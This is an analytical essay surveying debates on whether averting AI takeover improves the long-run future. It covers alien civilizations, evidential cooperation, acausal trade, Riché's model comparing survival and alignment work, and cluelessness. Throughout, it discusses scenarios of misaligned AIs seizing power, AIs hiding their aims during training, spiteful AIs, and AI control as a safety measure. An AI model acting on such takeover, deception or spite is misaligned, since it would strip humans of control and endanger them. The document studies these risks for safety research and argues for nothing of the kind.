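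Buhler argues that the careful group can't leave every precaution until after it expands. If its ships use suffering minds, the harm happens on the way, and if it hasn't planned for conflict, it may meet a hostile rival before it is ready. People who care most about suffering also tend to be the most doubtful about colonizing space at all.

A delay for planning hardly matters in competition between civilizations. In the earlier example, even a civilization that spends a million years on safety checks loses only about 0.1% of the distance to a border 500 million light years away. A permanent handicap would matter more. If the careful civilization's ships travelled at 90% of the speed of light and its rival's at almost 100%, the border would be about 26 million light years closer to it, a loss of about 5%. It would have to wait more than 50 million years to lose as much through delay. But it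 isn't clear why kindness should make ships slower, since the precautions mostly concern what colonists do after they arrive.

Within a single civilization, where factions compete for the same stars, even a year's delay could be decisive. The careful faction could avoid this disadvantage by getting everyone to agree on rules before any ship leaves. Buhler doubts that it could join the others and urge caution, because they would tend to push out members who slowed them down. The argument is therefore strongest for a disorderly race from Earth, and weak for competition between distant civilizations or for a future where one government or AI controls the launches.

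Brauner and Grosse-Holz take a more hopeful view, drawn from Paul Christiano, that long competition rewards patience. A selfish person has little reason to plan for a galaxy that takes a billion years to reach, but someone who wants to do good does. DiGiovanni points out that a paperclip maximizer would be patient too. Competition may therefore select against ordinary selfishness without selecting for concern about suffering.

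Buhler is deeply uncertain how much this effect matters. If it were strong, it would lower the value of human-directed futures as well as alien ones. Averting a takeover would then do less good, because the people who kept control would later lose out to colonists who didn't care.

### Is an AI-run future worse than nothing?

The clearest disagreement about the sign of m arose in *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, the 2024 discussion in which Greenblatt rated an AI-run future well above an empty one. The researcher Wei Dai was very uncertain but thought such a future probably had negative expected value, partly because Dai gives some weight to suffering-focused ethics.

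Greenblatt replied that he saw no strong reason to expect an AI to want extreme suffering. He expected its aims to produce almost nothing of value, with some chance of something good. It might cause suffering incidentally, but he thought this would be much less bad, for the same amount of computing, than the best experiences are good. He guessed that the worst possible use of computing might be about five times as bad as the best is good. Dai thought the ratio might be higher.

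Even a small amount of suffering could make m negative. In an invented example, an AI devotes 1% of its resources to the best possible use, worth 1 per unit, and the other 99% causes incidental suffering of 0.001 per unit. Humans devote 10% to the best use and cause no suffering. The AI's future totals about 0.009 and the human one 0.1, so m is 0.09. If suffering counts ten times as much, m is roughly 0, and if it counts fifty times as much, m is about −0.4. Deliberate harm would have a larger effect per unit of resources. With Greenblatt's factor of five, an AI that devoted 0.2% of its resources to the worst possible use would cancel all the good from the 1%.

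DiGiovanni gave a further reason for pessimism. If a very good future needs freedom, knowledge, friendship and much else at once, an AI that doesn't aim for such a future will almost certainly fail to produce one. But pain seems bad on its own, so the same AI could easily produce something terrible by accident. This makes a slightly negative m quite plausible even if the AI has no harmful goals. A strongly negative m seems to require either that we give suffering a large weight or that the AI has a reason to cause harm on purpose. Greenblatt and Dai also disagreed about whether dealings with distant civilizations would raise or lower the value of an AI-run future.

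For most people who expect human-directed futures to be good, a negative m strengthens the case for averting takeover. In the example, it raises the gain from 0.91 to 1.4. The exception is the strongly suffering-focused view, where the answer depends on who would cause less suffering, and researchers disagree about that. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly all moral views would favour colonization guided by human values over colonization by an AI with arbitrary ones. DiGiovanni very tentatively found it plausible that unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans.

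*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) warns that AI aligned with today's values could preserve our present neglect of suffering, perhaps permanently. A failed attempt at alignment might also be worse than no attempt. An AI that tried to create as many happy minds as possible, but had a slightly wrong idea of happiness, might fill galaxies with minds that suffer. An AI that only maximized paperclips would not be trying to create happy minds, so it would have no reason to make this mistake.

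## Do dealings between civilizations change the answer?

The gain from averting takeover, 1 − m, leaves out aliens because they would hold the same territory whether humans or an AI ran Earth's civilization. But how well they do there might depend on which of the two is in charge. An AI from Earth could trade with, fight or threaten them, and humans might treat them differently. Some researchers also argue that civilizations too far apart to ever meet can still influence one another, because each reasons about what similar agents will do.

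### Neighbours who meet

In Finnveden's 2019 simulation, aliens end up with 95% of the reachable universe and Earth's civilization with 5%. Aliens then have 19 times as much space as we do, so even a small change in how they fare could matter. Suppose that living near a hostile AI, rather than peaceful humans, reduces the value they produce by 1%, because they fight or divert resources to defence. If alien-run space has a relative value of 0.7, the loss is 19 × 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.13. With m at 0.2, this raises the gain from averting takeover from 0.8 to 0.93.

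The 1% is invented and may be too high, because most alien territory would be far from Earth's. The correction could also be negative. Humans have fought many wars, and if an AI would be a better neighbour to aliens, averting takeover gains less than 1 − m.

Trade could make both sides better off, especially if the same resources can serve both their goals. If one civilization wants happy minds and another wants knowledge, both can get most of what they want from a galaxy of happy scholars.

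Bargaining could also end in war. Suppose two civilizations dispute 100 galaxies. The first to commit to fighting unless it gets 70 has an advantage, because the other must then choose between accepting 30 and going to war. But if each commits before learning that the other has, they will fight. Researchers call this a commitment race, and DiGiovanni doubts that intelligence alone would prevent it. When the two sides differ in size or aims, several ways of dividing the galaxies may seem fair. AIs might show each other their code, but each would still have to check that the code it saw was the code running the other AI.

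Greenblatt was more optimistic in the 2024 discussion that Neyman started. He argued that carrying out threats wastes resources. He also thought an agent could avoid foolish commitments by resolving to act as though it had always followed whatever policy it later recognizes as reasonable. He wasn't sure that this works in theory, but expected it to work in practice. Wei Dai was less hopeful. Humans would have to avoid commitment races too, so these races favor averting takeover only if the AI would handle them worse. A spiteful AI, or one whose values rule out compromise, would probably handle them worse.

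### Cooperation without contact

Most of the universe is too far away for anything we send to reach, and it may contain a vast number of civilizations. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues that we can cooperate with some of them anyway. This idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and Finnveden made the 18% estimate for aliens while studying it.

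Suppose two civilizations, A and B, can never interact, even by exchanging signals. Each cares about what happens everywhere, including in the other's region, but they want different things. Each can use its region purely for its own aims, which produces 10 units of what it wants and none of what the other wants. Or it can compromise, which produces 8 units of what it wants and 6 of what the other wants.

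| | B compromises | B suits itself |
|---|---|---|
| A compromises | A gets 14, B gets 14 | A gets 8, B gets 16 |
| A suits itself | A gets 16, B gets 8 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more units by suiting itself. The same is true of B, so if both suit themselves, each gets 10 units when each could have had 14. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

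Now suppose A knows that B thinks exactly as it does. If A compromises, it can be sure that B is compromising too, and if A suits itself, so does B. A is therefore choosing between 14 and 10. Under evidential decision theory, A should compromise because doing so is evidence that B does too, even though A's choice has no effect on B.

The two civilizations needn't be identical. A loses 2 units by compromising and gains 6 if B compromises. So compromising is the better bet for A if its probability of dealing with a B that compromises is more than about 33 percentage points higher when A compromises than when it doesn't (for example, 70% rather than 30%).

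With many civilizations, cooperation can make sense even if our choice has much less influence on each one. Oesterheld compares the situation to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains many blue balls, even though any given ball probably isn't blue. The civilizations we help also don't have to be the ones that help us. If A can help only B, B only C, and C only A, all three still do better when they all help.

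### How much more would aliens' aims count?

Our choices are also evidence about what civilizations that share our values do, and this favours selfishness. If we promote our own values, they probably do too, and we value what they produce. Finnveden weighs the two effects with a simple model that compares a benefit of x units to our own values with a benefit of one unit to the values of a randomly chosen civilization.

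Let f be the average overlap between other civilizations' values and ours, which Finnveden puts at 18%. Without ECL, one unit of benefit to a random civilization is worth 0.18 units to us, so we should help it only if x is below 0.18.

To see what ECL changes, suppose that 18 of every hundred distant civilizations share our values completely and the other 82 don't share them at all. Suppose also that our choice raises the chance of a matching choice by 3 percentage points for each civilization in the first group and by 1 point for each in the second.

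- If we help ourselves, an extra 0.54 civilizations (18 × 3%) with our values do the same. Each is worth x to us, so the total is 0.54x. The others help themselves too, but we don't value what they get.
- If we help a random civilization, an extra 1.36 civilizations (18 × 3% + 82 × 1%) do the same. Each of these acts is worth 0.18 to us on average, for a total of about 0.24.

The two options are equal when x is about 0.45. We should therefore count a benefit to a random civilization at 45% of a benefit to ourselves, which is about 2.5 times the original 18%. (Our own act hardly affects these totals because there are so many other civilizations.)

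In general, the weight is f + r(1 − f), where r is our influence on civilizations that don't share our values divided by our influence on those that do. The example uses Finnveden's guess of one third for r. Finnveden writes this ratio as b/a, where *a* measures influence, not the relative value of an alien-run future.

| Ratio of influence, r | Weight if f = 0.18 | Weight if f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
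| 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| ⅓ | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

ECL makes the biggest proportional difference to people who otherwise care little about aliens. When r is one third, ECL multiplies the weight by 2.5 in the middle column and by 17 in the last. Finnveden felt "pretty clueless" about r, and expected further thought to lead to a multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

The model assumes that other civilizations face choices much like ours. It also assumes that our choices are no evidence of what misaligned AIs would choose, but Finnveden thinks that including AI-run civilizations would at most double the value of helping distant civilizations.

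### What the extra weight does to the value of averting takeover

The higher weight applies to harm as well as help. Suppose again that an AI from Earth destroys 1% of what aliens would achieve in a territory 19 times the size of Earth's. By the aliens' standards, that is as large a loss as 19% of Earth's region would be by ours. It counts as a loss of about 0.03 with a weight of 18%, and about 0.09 with a weight of 45%. Even if f were zero, meaning we saw no value in what these aliens wanted, it would still count as 0.06 because of r. ECL therefore gives a reason to protect aliens' projects that doesn't depend on our valuing those projects.

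A civilization that takes over our space after we go extinct also counts for more. If aliens would take 64% of it and we give their values 18% as much weight as our own, averting extinction gains 0.88. If we give them 45% as much weight, it gains 0.71. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden says he would be surprised if ECL led us to care about random aliens' values more than half as much as our own. If that is right, extinction would lose at least half the value even if aliens were certain to take everything.

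The same reasoning might also give us a reason to care about what misaligned AIs want, which would raise m. If our choices were even slightly informative about the choices of distant AIs, helping an AI here would be evidence that AIs elsewhere help civilizations like ours. Finnveden considers this more speculative, since an AI's mind probably differs from ours more than an evolved alien's does. Finnveden also doesn't think it greatly reduces the value of alignment work. If r were 0.05, for example, an AI whose values didn't overlap with ours at all would get a weight of only 0.05.

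ECL could also make suffering count for more. Many species might agree that suffering is bad but have very different ideas of a good future. Finnveden calculates that preventing suffering becomes five times as valuable if ten times as many civilizations share our view of suffering as share our positive vision, and our choices are half as informative about the larger group. A future in which an AI caused suffering would then look worse than it does on our values alone.

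### Trade at a distance

Civilizations might also make deals without meeting, which is called acausal trade. ECL relies on similar agents making similar choices, whereas in acausal trade each side does something for the other only if it predicts that the other will do its part. These predictions might require detailed simulations, so superintelligent AIs would probably be the ones making such deals.

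Trade of this kind could make an AI-run future better than the AI's aims would suggest. A distant civilization that values happiness might make paperclips in its region if an AI here that wants paperclips devotes part of its region to happy minds. Finnveden also suggests that an AI might give humanity "a solar-system-sized utopia" instead of killing everyone. This would require someone elsewhere to care specifically about species in our position and to prefer saving them to other uses of the same resources.

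In Neyman's discussion, Greenblatt guessed that perhaps half the value of an AI-run future comes from acausal trade and half from what the AI itself wants. His estimates of about 0.11 for AI control and 0.67 for human control, relative to control by Greenblatt himself, left trade out. If trade provides half the value of AI control, the total is about 0.22. Humans would trade too, and Greenblatt tentatively put the gains from trade at 10% of the value of our universe, which raises human control to about 0.77. With trade included, m rises from 0.17 to 0.29, but the loss from a takeover stays at about 0.55 because trade adds roughly the same amount to both futures.

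Dai replied that an unaligned AI could also do damage at a distance. There may be AIs elsewhere that a clever enough agent could manipulate just by being the kind of agent they expect to deal with. An unaligned AI from Earth would compete with better civilizations to exploit those AIs. Dai also thought it plausible that most of the good or harm any civilization does comes from its influence on distant places, since our universe is such a small part of everything that exists. The harm an unaligned AI did there could then far outweigh any good it did here.

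Greenblatt considered the worry about manipulation reasonable but expected the effect to be small. He thought it unlikely that extortion would consume more than 5% of usable resources, weighted by how much we care about them. He answered the argument from size by saying that a civilization's influence on others should be proportional to how much they care about what it does with its resources. If our universe is a tiny part of the whole, others will care about it only a little, so our influence shrinks along with our direct importance. He agreed that trade might still account for most of the value if civilizations differ a lot in which places they care about. He said he was wildly uncertain about both the gains from trade and the losses from extortion, and no existing evidence could settle either number.

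### What would the existing powers want?

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) asks what the "cosmic host" would want us to do. The host is whatever beings already have the most influence at the largest scale. They might be civilizations spanning galaxies, superintelligent AIs, gods, or the people running a simulation we live in. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, mainly because there are several independent ways it could.

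The host may have norms, and Bostrom argues that we have moral as well as prudential reasons to respect them. He compares us to a traveller who shares a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open. Even if the traveller is strong enough to force it shut, the others' wishes count. The host would also know far more than we do about nearly everything, possibly including ethics. Bostrom concludes that we should try to make any superintelligence we build a "good cosmic citizen", modest, law-abiding and helpful to others.

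A good cosmic citizen needn't be aligned with humans. What the host cares about most, Bostrom suggests, is how cooperative the new AI is, and this depends partly on how easily it can be satisfied. Humans are easily satisfied in this sense, since most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI that would take the gamble has more reason to fight for extra space. Whether the host would want us to succeed at alignment therefore depends on what failure usually produces:

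- If failed alignment produces AIs that want as much as possible, but for many different and competing purposes, the host would probably prefer that we succeed.
- If failure almost always produces the same goal everywhere, and the host consists mostly of AIs that resulted from it, the host may prefer that we fail. Our AI would then want what the host wants.

Bostrom also considers an argument that the host should be indifferent because, if it consists of AIs built by species like us, any AI we build is one more draw from the same distribution. Riché similarly treats humans and aliens as draws from one pool. Bostrom finds the argument very shaky, since the host might not come from species like us, and AIs with the same kind of goal can still be rivals. For example, an AI that wants high reward for itself gains nothing from a new AI that seeks its own reward.

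Bostrom's argument is hard to apply because nobody knows what the host wants. The second case also raises doubts about deferring to the host. If most of the powerful beings in the universe were AIs that had overthrown their makers, it isn't clear why their shared preferences would deserve moral respect. The comparison with the traveller works because the other passengers have a fair claim to the compartment. Bostrom's advice to make an AI modest and cooperative is easier to defend, since it would benefit nearly any neighbour. He adds that giving an AI easily satisfied goals might be technically easier than aligning it fully with what humans want.

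### Do distant decisions really go together?

ECL matters only if our choices are evidence about the choices of civilizations with different values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that they are, at least for humans and early AIs, and probably for advanced superintelligences too. On DiGiovanni's model of decision-making, agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with others. If so, Finnveden's r would be close to zero, and the weight on aliens' values would fall back towards f.

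In a forum comment, DiGiovanni gave one reason, drawing on work by Sylvester Kollin. Some people defend cooperation by appealing to functional decision theory, under which all agents who follow the same decision procedure should expect to reach the same answer. But no real agent can carry out the ideal procedure, because it takes far too much computation. Real agents use shortcuts, and two of them are extremely unlikely to use exactly the same ones unless they are exact copies. Exact copies have the same values, so they have nothing to trade.

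Buhler makes a similar case in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023). Suppose Alice has just eaten lunch and must guess whose decisions match hers. Alice before lunch is a much better candidate than an alien who happens to accept the same decision theory, and even she might decide differently, because people weigh the same argument differently depending on their mood or on who presents it. When two agents' decisions match, the most likely explanation is a common origin, which would probably give them similar values too. Some agents with different values may still make matching decisions, but Buhler doubts that anyone could predict what those agents value. Someone who tried to help them would probably give up resources and get nothing in return.

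The best reply is that the decision to cooperate can be very abstract. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of answers to common objections, agents in completely different circumstances might all consider whether to commit to helping whoever else cooperates. The argument for committing is much the same whatever one's values are, so Alice's decision may be good evidence about the alien's. A commenter objected that intending to help others isn't the same as helping them. Years later, Alice will face a concrete choice between her own aims and someone else's, and what she does then may be evidence only about agents in that situation.

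This objection is serious, since an agent gains nothing from others' good intentions unless they act on them. Finnveden also acknowledges that a person's choice may be especially informative about people with similar values, but still thinks it is at least 10% as informative about people with different ones. That guess was about other humans, who share our biology and much of our culture, so r could easily be lower for aliens. If r is 0.02, the weight on a random civilization's values is about 0.20 instead of 0.18, and the harm in the earlier example counts as 0.04 instead of 0.09.

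## Which kinds of work gain or lose if aliens would fill the gap?

If aliens would fill the gap, that changes the value of preventing pandemics and the value of aligning AI differently. Maxime Riché built a simple model of this difference in 2025. It starts from Riché's estimate that aliens would recover 75% of the average value of Earth's civilization if nobody from Earth expanded (a neutrality ratio of 0.75).

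### Riché's model

In the model, an aligned civilization from Earth is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth 0. Let S be the chance that Earth produces an expansionist civilization of either kind, P(A|S) the chance that such a civilization would be aligned, and C the value aliens would produce in its place. The expected value of the future is then S × P(A|S) + (1 − S) × C.

In Riché's optimistic scenario, humanity aligns its AI half the time, aligned AI always expands, and misaligned AI expands half the time. S is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, and P(A|S) is about 0.67. C is 75% of P(A|S), or 0.5.

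These numbers give the gain from each kind of success:

- Preventing a pandemic or nuclear war that would have ended civilization gains 0.67 − 0.5, or 0.17. Without aliens it would gain 0.67.
- Keeping a misaligned AI from expanding gains 0.5, because aliens use the space instead. Without aliens it would gain nothing.
- Replacing a misaligned civilization with an aligned one gains 1 with or without aliens.

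The same effort doesn't change every probability by the same amount, however. In the main results, Riché assumes that a given effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor wherever they start, so work that could raise a 50% chance to 60% could raise a 1% chance only to about 1.5%. To allow for this, Riché multiplies each gain by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success before the work. In the pessimistic scenario, humanity has only a 1% chance of aligning its AI.

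| Kind of work | Optimistic, no aliens | Optimistic, ratio 0.75 | Pessimistic, no aliens | Pessimistic, ratio 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing nuclear or biological extinction | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Keeping misaligned AI from expanding | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Making Earth's civilization more likely to be aligned | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Half on survival, half on alignment | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

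The last row is Riché's picture of how AI safety researchers were trying in 2024 to ensure both that humanity survived and that its AI was aligned. Riché thinks they should move towards the third row, where survival no longer matters much in itself. Keeping misaligned AI from expanding, which Riché treats as one part of "Plan B" work, goes from worthless to nearly as valuable as the mixed approach in the optimistic scenario.

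Preventing extinction loses three quarters of its value if aliens would fill the gap. By Riché's count, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave 4% of its 2024 funding to biosecurity and 18.4% to risks from advanced AI, so such a cut could shift substantial funding. Funding need not change if biosecurity work is more than four times as effective at the margin as people had assumed it must be to deserve its share. In the March 2025 debate, Riché put the reduction at 75% to 90%. A larger reduction would require learning, for instance, that another species would quickly replace us on Earth, or that civilizations often arise around red dwarfs.

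The comparison between the second and third rows is less reliable than it looks, because Riché's formulas for the table leave out two factors. Restraining misaligned AI helps only if alignment fails, and alignment work helps only if Earth expands at all. Including these factors changes the optimistic figures to 0.06 for restraining AI and 0.17 for alignment, so restraining AI falls from just over half as valuable as alignment to just over a third. In the pessimistic scenario, its relative value rises from about a fifth to over a third.

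### Could preventing extinction do harm?

Riché thinks it possible, though unlikely, that some AI safety work makes the long-run future worse. The main example is AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. Control works best on weak AIs, which are also the most likely to kill everyone and then fail to survive. Stopping a weak AI might therefore give humanity time to build a stronger misaligned AI that kills everyone and then colonizes space.

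Rescuing humanity from the weak AI loses expected value only for someone who has specific reasons to think that humanity is unusually bad at alignment or has unusually bad values. Suppose the surviving humans have a 30% chance of aligning the AI's successor, which expands whether or not it is aligned. Their future is worth 0.3. If aliens would have produced 0.5, the rescue loses 0.2, but that assumes aliens are much better than us at alignment. If aliens also succeed only 30% of the time, the neutrality ratio makes the aliens' future worth about 0.23, and the rescue gains 0.07.

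The example also leaves out the roughly eight billion people whom the weak AI would kill. Developers can use controlled AIs to do alignment research, which could raise the 30%.

### What if misaligned AI has some value?

Riché describes assigning zero value to misaligned AI as a middle position between expecting it to do some good and expecting it to do harm. Riché also calls releasing a misaligned AI "strongly negative", which follows from the model because the AI would displace aliens who might do well.

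This loss shrinks if a misaligned AI's future is worth 0.2, Ryan Greenblatt's midpoint, instead of zero. In the optimistic scenario, the average civilization from Earth is then worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0.2, or about 0.73. Aliens build misaligned AIs too, so the value of their future rises from 0.5 to 75% of 0.73, or 0.55. Keeping our own misaligned AI from expanding therefore gains 0.55 − 0.2, or 0.35. Doing so would stop being worthwhile only if misaligned AI were worth more than about 0.67.

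In the pessimistic scenario, the break-even value is only about 0.06. At a value of 0.2, restraining the AI loses about 0.04, since nearly all the aliens have also lost control of their AI and they leave some of the space unused. This weakens the case for a backup plan, because the people who most expect alignment to fail here have the least reason to leave space to aliens, unless they think aliens are better at alignment.

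The alien share matters just as much. Riché's lowest estimate of it is at most 1%. At that level, preventing extinction keeps nearly all its value, and restraining an AI worth 0.2 does harm.

### How often would a misaligned AI stay at home?

Riché assumes that half of misaligned AIs never expand. On that assumption, nobody from Earth settles space in many futures, so making survival more likely differs greatly from making Earth's civilization better. If almost every takeover leads to expansion, the difference nearly disappears. Riché accepts that the advice to focus on alignment would then change little in practice, because there would be little left to gain from efforts to ensure survival.

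Most of the estimates from the debate support this. In the online symposium that Tremlett organized, Fin Moorhouse put the chance that intelligent life from Earth dies out this century well below 1%, largely because he found it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that would leave no AI behind. MacAskill gave a 1% to 5% chance of passing the point of no return for such an extinction, and by the following year had lowered this type of estimate to below 1%. A voter in the debate's discussion thread thought the danger of such an extinction came mostly from future wars.

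Riché has two reasons to expect more failures, besides the argument that AIs could destroy humanity before they could survive without it. AIs might make much worse decisions than usual because they are fighting one another too quickly to think. And developers may train AIs not to care about their own survival or the distant future. This last reason is weakest for the AIs that matter here, because an AI that has overthrown its makers has probably not absorbed all the restraint they tried to teach it. Together, the three reasons make a figure near 100% look overconfident, but none of them supports 50% in particular.

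If misaligned AI expands 98% of the time and the rest of the optimistic scenario stays the same, keeping one such AI at home would still add about 0.38. But under Riché's rule for effort, a probability so close to certainty is very hard to shift, so work on restraining misaligned AI is worth about 0.007 in the table's terms, compared with 0.25 for alignment. Restraining misaligned AI therefore looks most promising if many such AIs would stay at home anyway.

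### Better ways for alignment to fail

Stastny's *Plan B* (2025) starts from the view that some misaligned AIs would be better than others, though it is hard to know which traits to hope for. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* includes the hopes that a misaligned AI would be indifferent rather than malicious and that it wouldn't settle space. Indifference instead of malice would be good on almost any view, but whether it is good for the AI not to settle space depends on who would settle it instead.

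Spite is the clearest example of a trait worth removing from AIs whatever one thinks of aliens. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines it as wanting to frustrate what others want for its own sake. A spiteful AI would be more willing to fight, because it would count the other side's losses as a gain, and it might deliberately create suffering. Developers could accidentally encourage spite if they train several AIs together and keep whichever scores highest relative to the rest, because an AI can then win by harming its rivals. Scoring each AI on its own results would remove that incentive. Developers could also filter acts of revenge out of the human behaviour that AIs learn to imitate.

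Reducing spite could backfire if alignment succeeds. Misaligned rivals might offer an aligned AI worse terms if they knew it wouldn't retaliate out of spite. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know how developers trained the AI. If the AI turns out misaligned, its rivals have no human values to exploit, so this danger doesn't arise.

A misaligned AI could also be kind to the humans already alive while giving up almost nothing. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests that treating AIs well now might make this more likely, if they learn a sense of fairness and treat humans well in return. Such kindness would hardly change the value of distant galaxies, but the survival of billions of people could depend on it.

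Another useful trait would be a strong dislike of risk, the subject of Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*. An AI might have a 50% chance of seizing everything and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, humans would have to offer it half the universe to make peace equally attractive. If it values resources by their square root, a quarter is enough, because the square root of ¼ is ½. Such an AI might never attempt a takeover, so making AIs risk-averse is partly a way to avoid needing a backup plan.

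These aims make sense whether or not aliens exist, but making an AI easier for aliens to deal with helps only if they do. The same is true of keeping the AI from spreading into space, unless the future it would create is worse than an empty one.

Restraint may also be harder to instil than a lack of spite. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* concedes that AIs may always learn some traits under enough training pressure, because those traits help with nearly any goal. Wanting more resources is a likely example. Spite is useful less often, although a reputation for it can make threats more believable.

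Someone who can shape a misaligned AI might still be unable to align it, partly because avoiding spite is a much simpler target than human values. Stastny adds that an AI hiding its aims to do well in training would behave the same way whatever those aims were. Training would therefore constrain them only loosely, and a small intervention might change them. In early experiments with language models, training aimed at such a change could make a hidden harmful behaviour less harmful without removing it.

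These are reasons to try, but weak evidence that it would work on a far more capable system. Forethought warns that training on familiar situations may not carry over to one where humans have lost control. Riché suggests first aiming for values that would be acceptable in a misaligned AI, then replacing them if the AI turns out to accept correction. That would avoid making a successfully aligned AI too cautious to settle space, but developers would still have to control some of an AI's values while failing to control the rest.

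Very few people work on these questions. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to add one to three researchers to its work on AI personalities in 2026 (*Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, 2025). Even a modest chance of success could justify a few more researchers, particularly to study spite.

### The case for improving the human future directly

The March 2025 debate counted surviving AIs as "we", so most work on AI takeover fell under improving the future rather than preventing extinction. This classification confused many people. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill proposed comparing four activities instead: ensuring that intelligent life from Earth has a future, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human control more likely.

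Aliens greatly reduce the value only of work that prevents total extinction. If Earth's civilization would expand with or without the work, aliens affect both outcomes equally and so cancel out of the comparison. MacAskill said the prospect of aliens had for some time been one reason to favour improving the future over preventing total extinction.

The AI researcher and grantmaker Tyler John used a toy model to illustrate how much could be gained by improving the future. Suppose there is a 90% chance of doom, and the best possible future is 1,000 times as good as the one we would get by default. If the default future is worth 1 and doom is worth 0, the expected value is 0.1. Removing the risk of doom raises it to 1, a gain of 0.9. Securing the best future while the risk stays at 90% raises it to 100, a gain of 99.9. John put the second option ahead by a factor of ten, but on these assumptions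 the factor is about 110, and even a 1% chance of securing the best future would be worth slightly more than removing the risk.

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI development, replied that the figure of 1,000 was arbitrary, and John agreed. Colbourn also argued that nobody can reach the best future without aligning superintelligent AI, which may be impossible. If the doom in the example were a pandemic and aliens recovered 75% of the lost value, the gain from removing it would fall from 0.9 to about 0.23. But Colbourn was worried about AI, and an AI that expanded would keep the aliens out, so the gain would stay at 0.9.

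It is harder to know whether anyone can improve the distant future on purpose. MacAskill argues mainly that such work is neglected. The US government values a life at roughly $10 million in its decisions, which implies that Americans would in principle pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people use distant galaxies well, or that a misaligned AI creates a somewhat better future after killing us. Other participants doubted that a figure designed for small risks is very informative about extinction. Even without that figure, the contrast holds, because most people want to stay alive and few have any view about other galaxies.

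MacAskill said he had once been very sceptical that work on AI takeover could achieve anything, and thought that research might make better futures tractable in the same way. Andreas Mogensen worried that, while extinction is permanent, improvements to values and institutions may fade over time. They would last only if something soon locked them in. MacAskill thinks such a lock-in is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction, because AI could enforce institutions or settlers could easily defend their star systems. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely.

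Much AI work may not require a choice between preventing extinction and improving the futures in which humanity survives. In the comments on Tremlett's announcement, Dan Keys compared a takeover to a serious car crash, which people avoid both because it might kill them and because they might survive it badly injured. Zach Stein-Perlman, however, suggested preventing small groups of humans from using AI to seize power, which would improve human-directed futures but do little to prevent extinction.

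When another participant asked what people would do differently, a commenter called OscarD found it surprisingly hard to name important examples. OscarD suggested that work on asteroids and supervolcanoes would matter less, as might AI control, while research on the rights of digital minds would matter more. Helping governments and companies understand advanced AI seemed useful either way. Although John argued that better futures are worth far more, he still spent more on preventing extinction, partly because he did not want to die in the next few years.

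## Does all this leave us clueless about whether averting takeover is good?

Estimates of m range from below zero to about 1, and estimates of s from under 1% to about 90%. Averaging over such wide ranges requires probabilities, and perhaps nobody has any worth using. If so, it may be impossible to say whether averting a takeover would make the long-run future better or worse, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

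### Two kinds of ignorance

If you help an old woman across the road, you both do everything else that day slightly later. This delays other people, some of whom conceive a child that night. A few seconds' difference changes which sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different child grows up, does different things and has different descendants. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves uses this example to argue that even a trivial act has unforeseen effects that probably dwarf the foreseen ones. The good and bad effects don't actually cancel out, because the net total of many random gains and losses tends to grow with the square root of their number. For example, 10,000 gains and losses of size 1 typically leave a net gain or loss on the order of 100.

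Greaves argues that this needn't trouble anyone making a decision, because the effects do cancel in expectation. Helping the woman might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might walking past her, by an exactly parallel chain of events. Nobody has reason to think either chain more likely, so together they don't change the expected value of helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

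We face complex cluelessness when we have specific reasons to think an act's long-run effects would be good, other specific reasons to think they would be bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they balance.

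A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. But even if the distinction holds, choosing between human, AI and alien futures is a complex case. AIs with bad values may be more likely to seize power, which is a reason to expect a low m, but AIs also learn human concepts from human writing, which is a reason to expect a higher one. Swapping "human" and "AI" in either argument doesn't produce an equally plausible argument for the other side.

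### Can we treat unknown civilizations as equals?

The principle of indifference gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. It seems right when we compare two alien civilizations, X and Y, that we know nothing about, because whatever we might guess about X we could equally guess about Y. Riché uses similar reasoning to rate humanity and aliens about equal.

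The symmetry is much weaker when one of the two civilizations is ours. We know something about humanity's moral record, and that some humans share our ideas of what is good. We may not know what these facts imply about the next billion years, which makes the case complex. As Greaves points out, inconclusive arguments on both sides don't oblige anyone to give each side a 50% chance.

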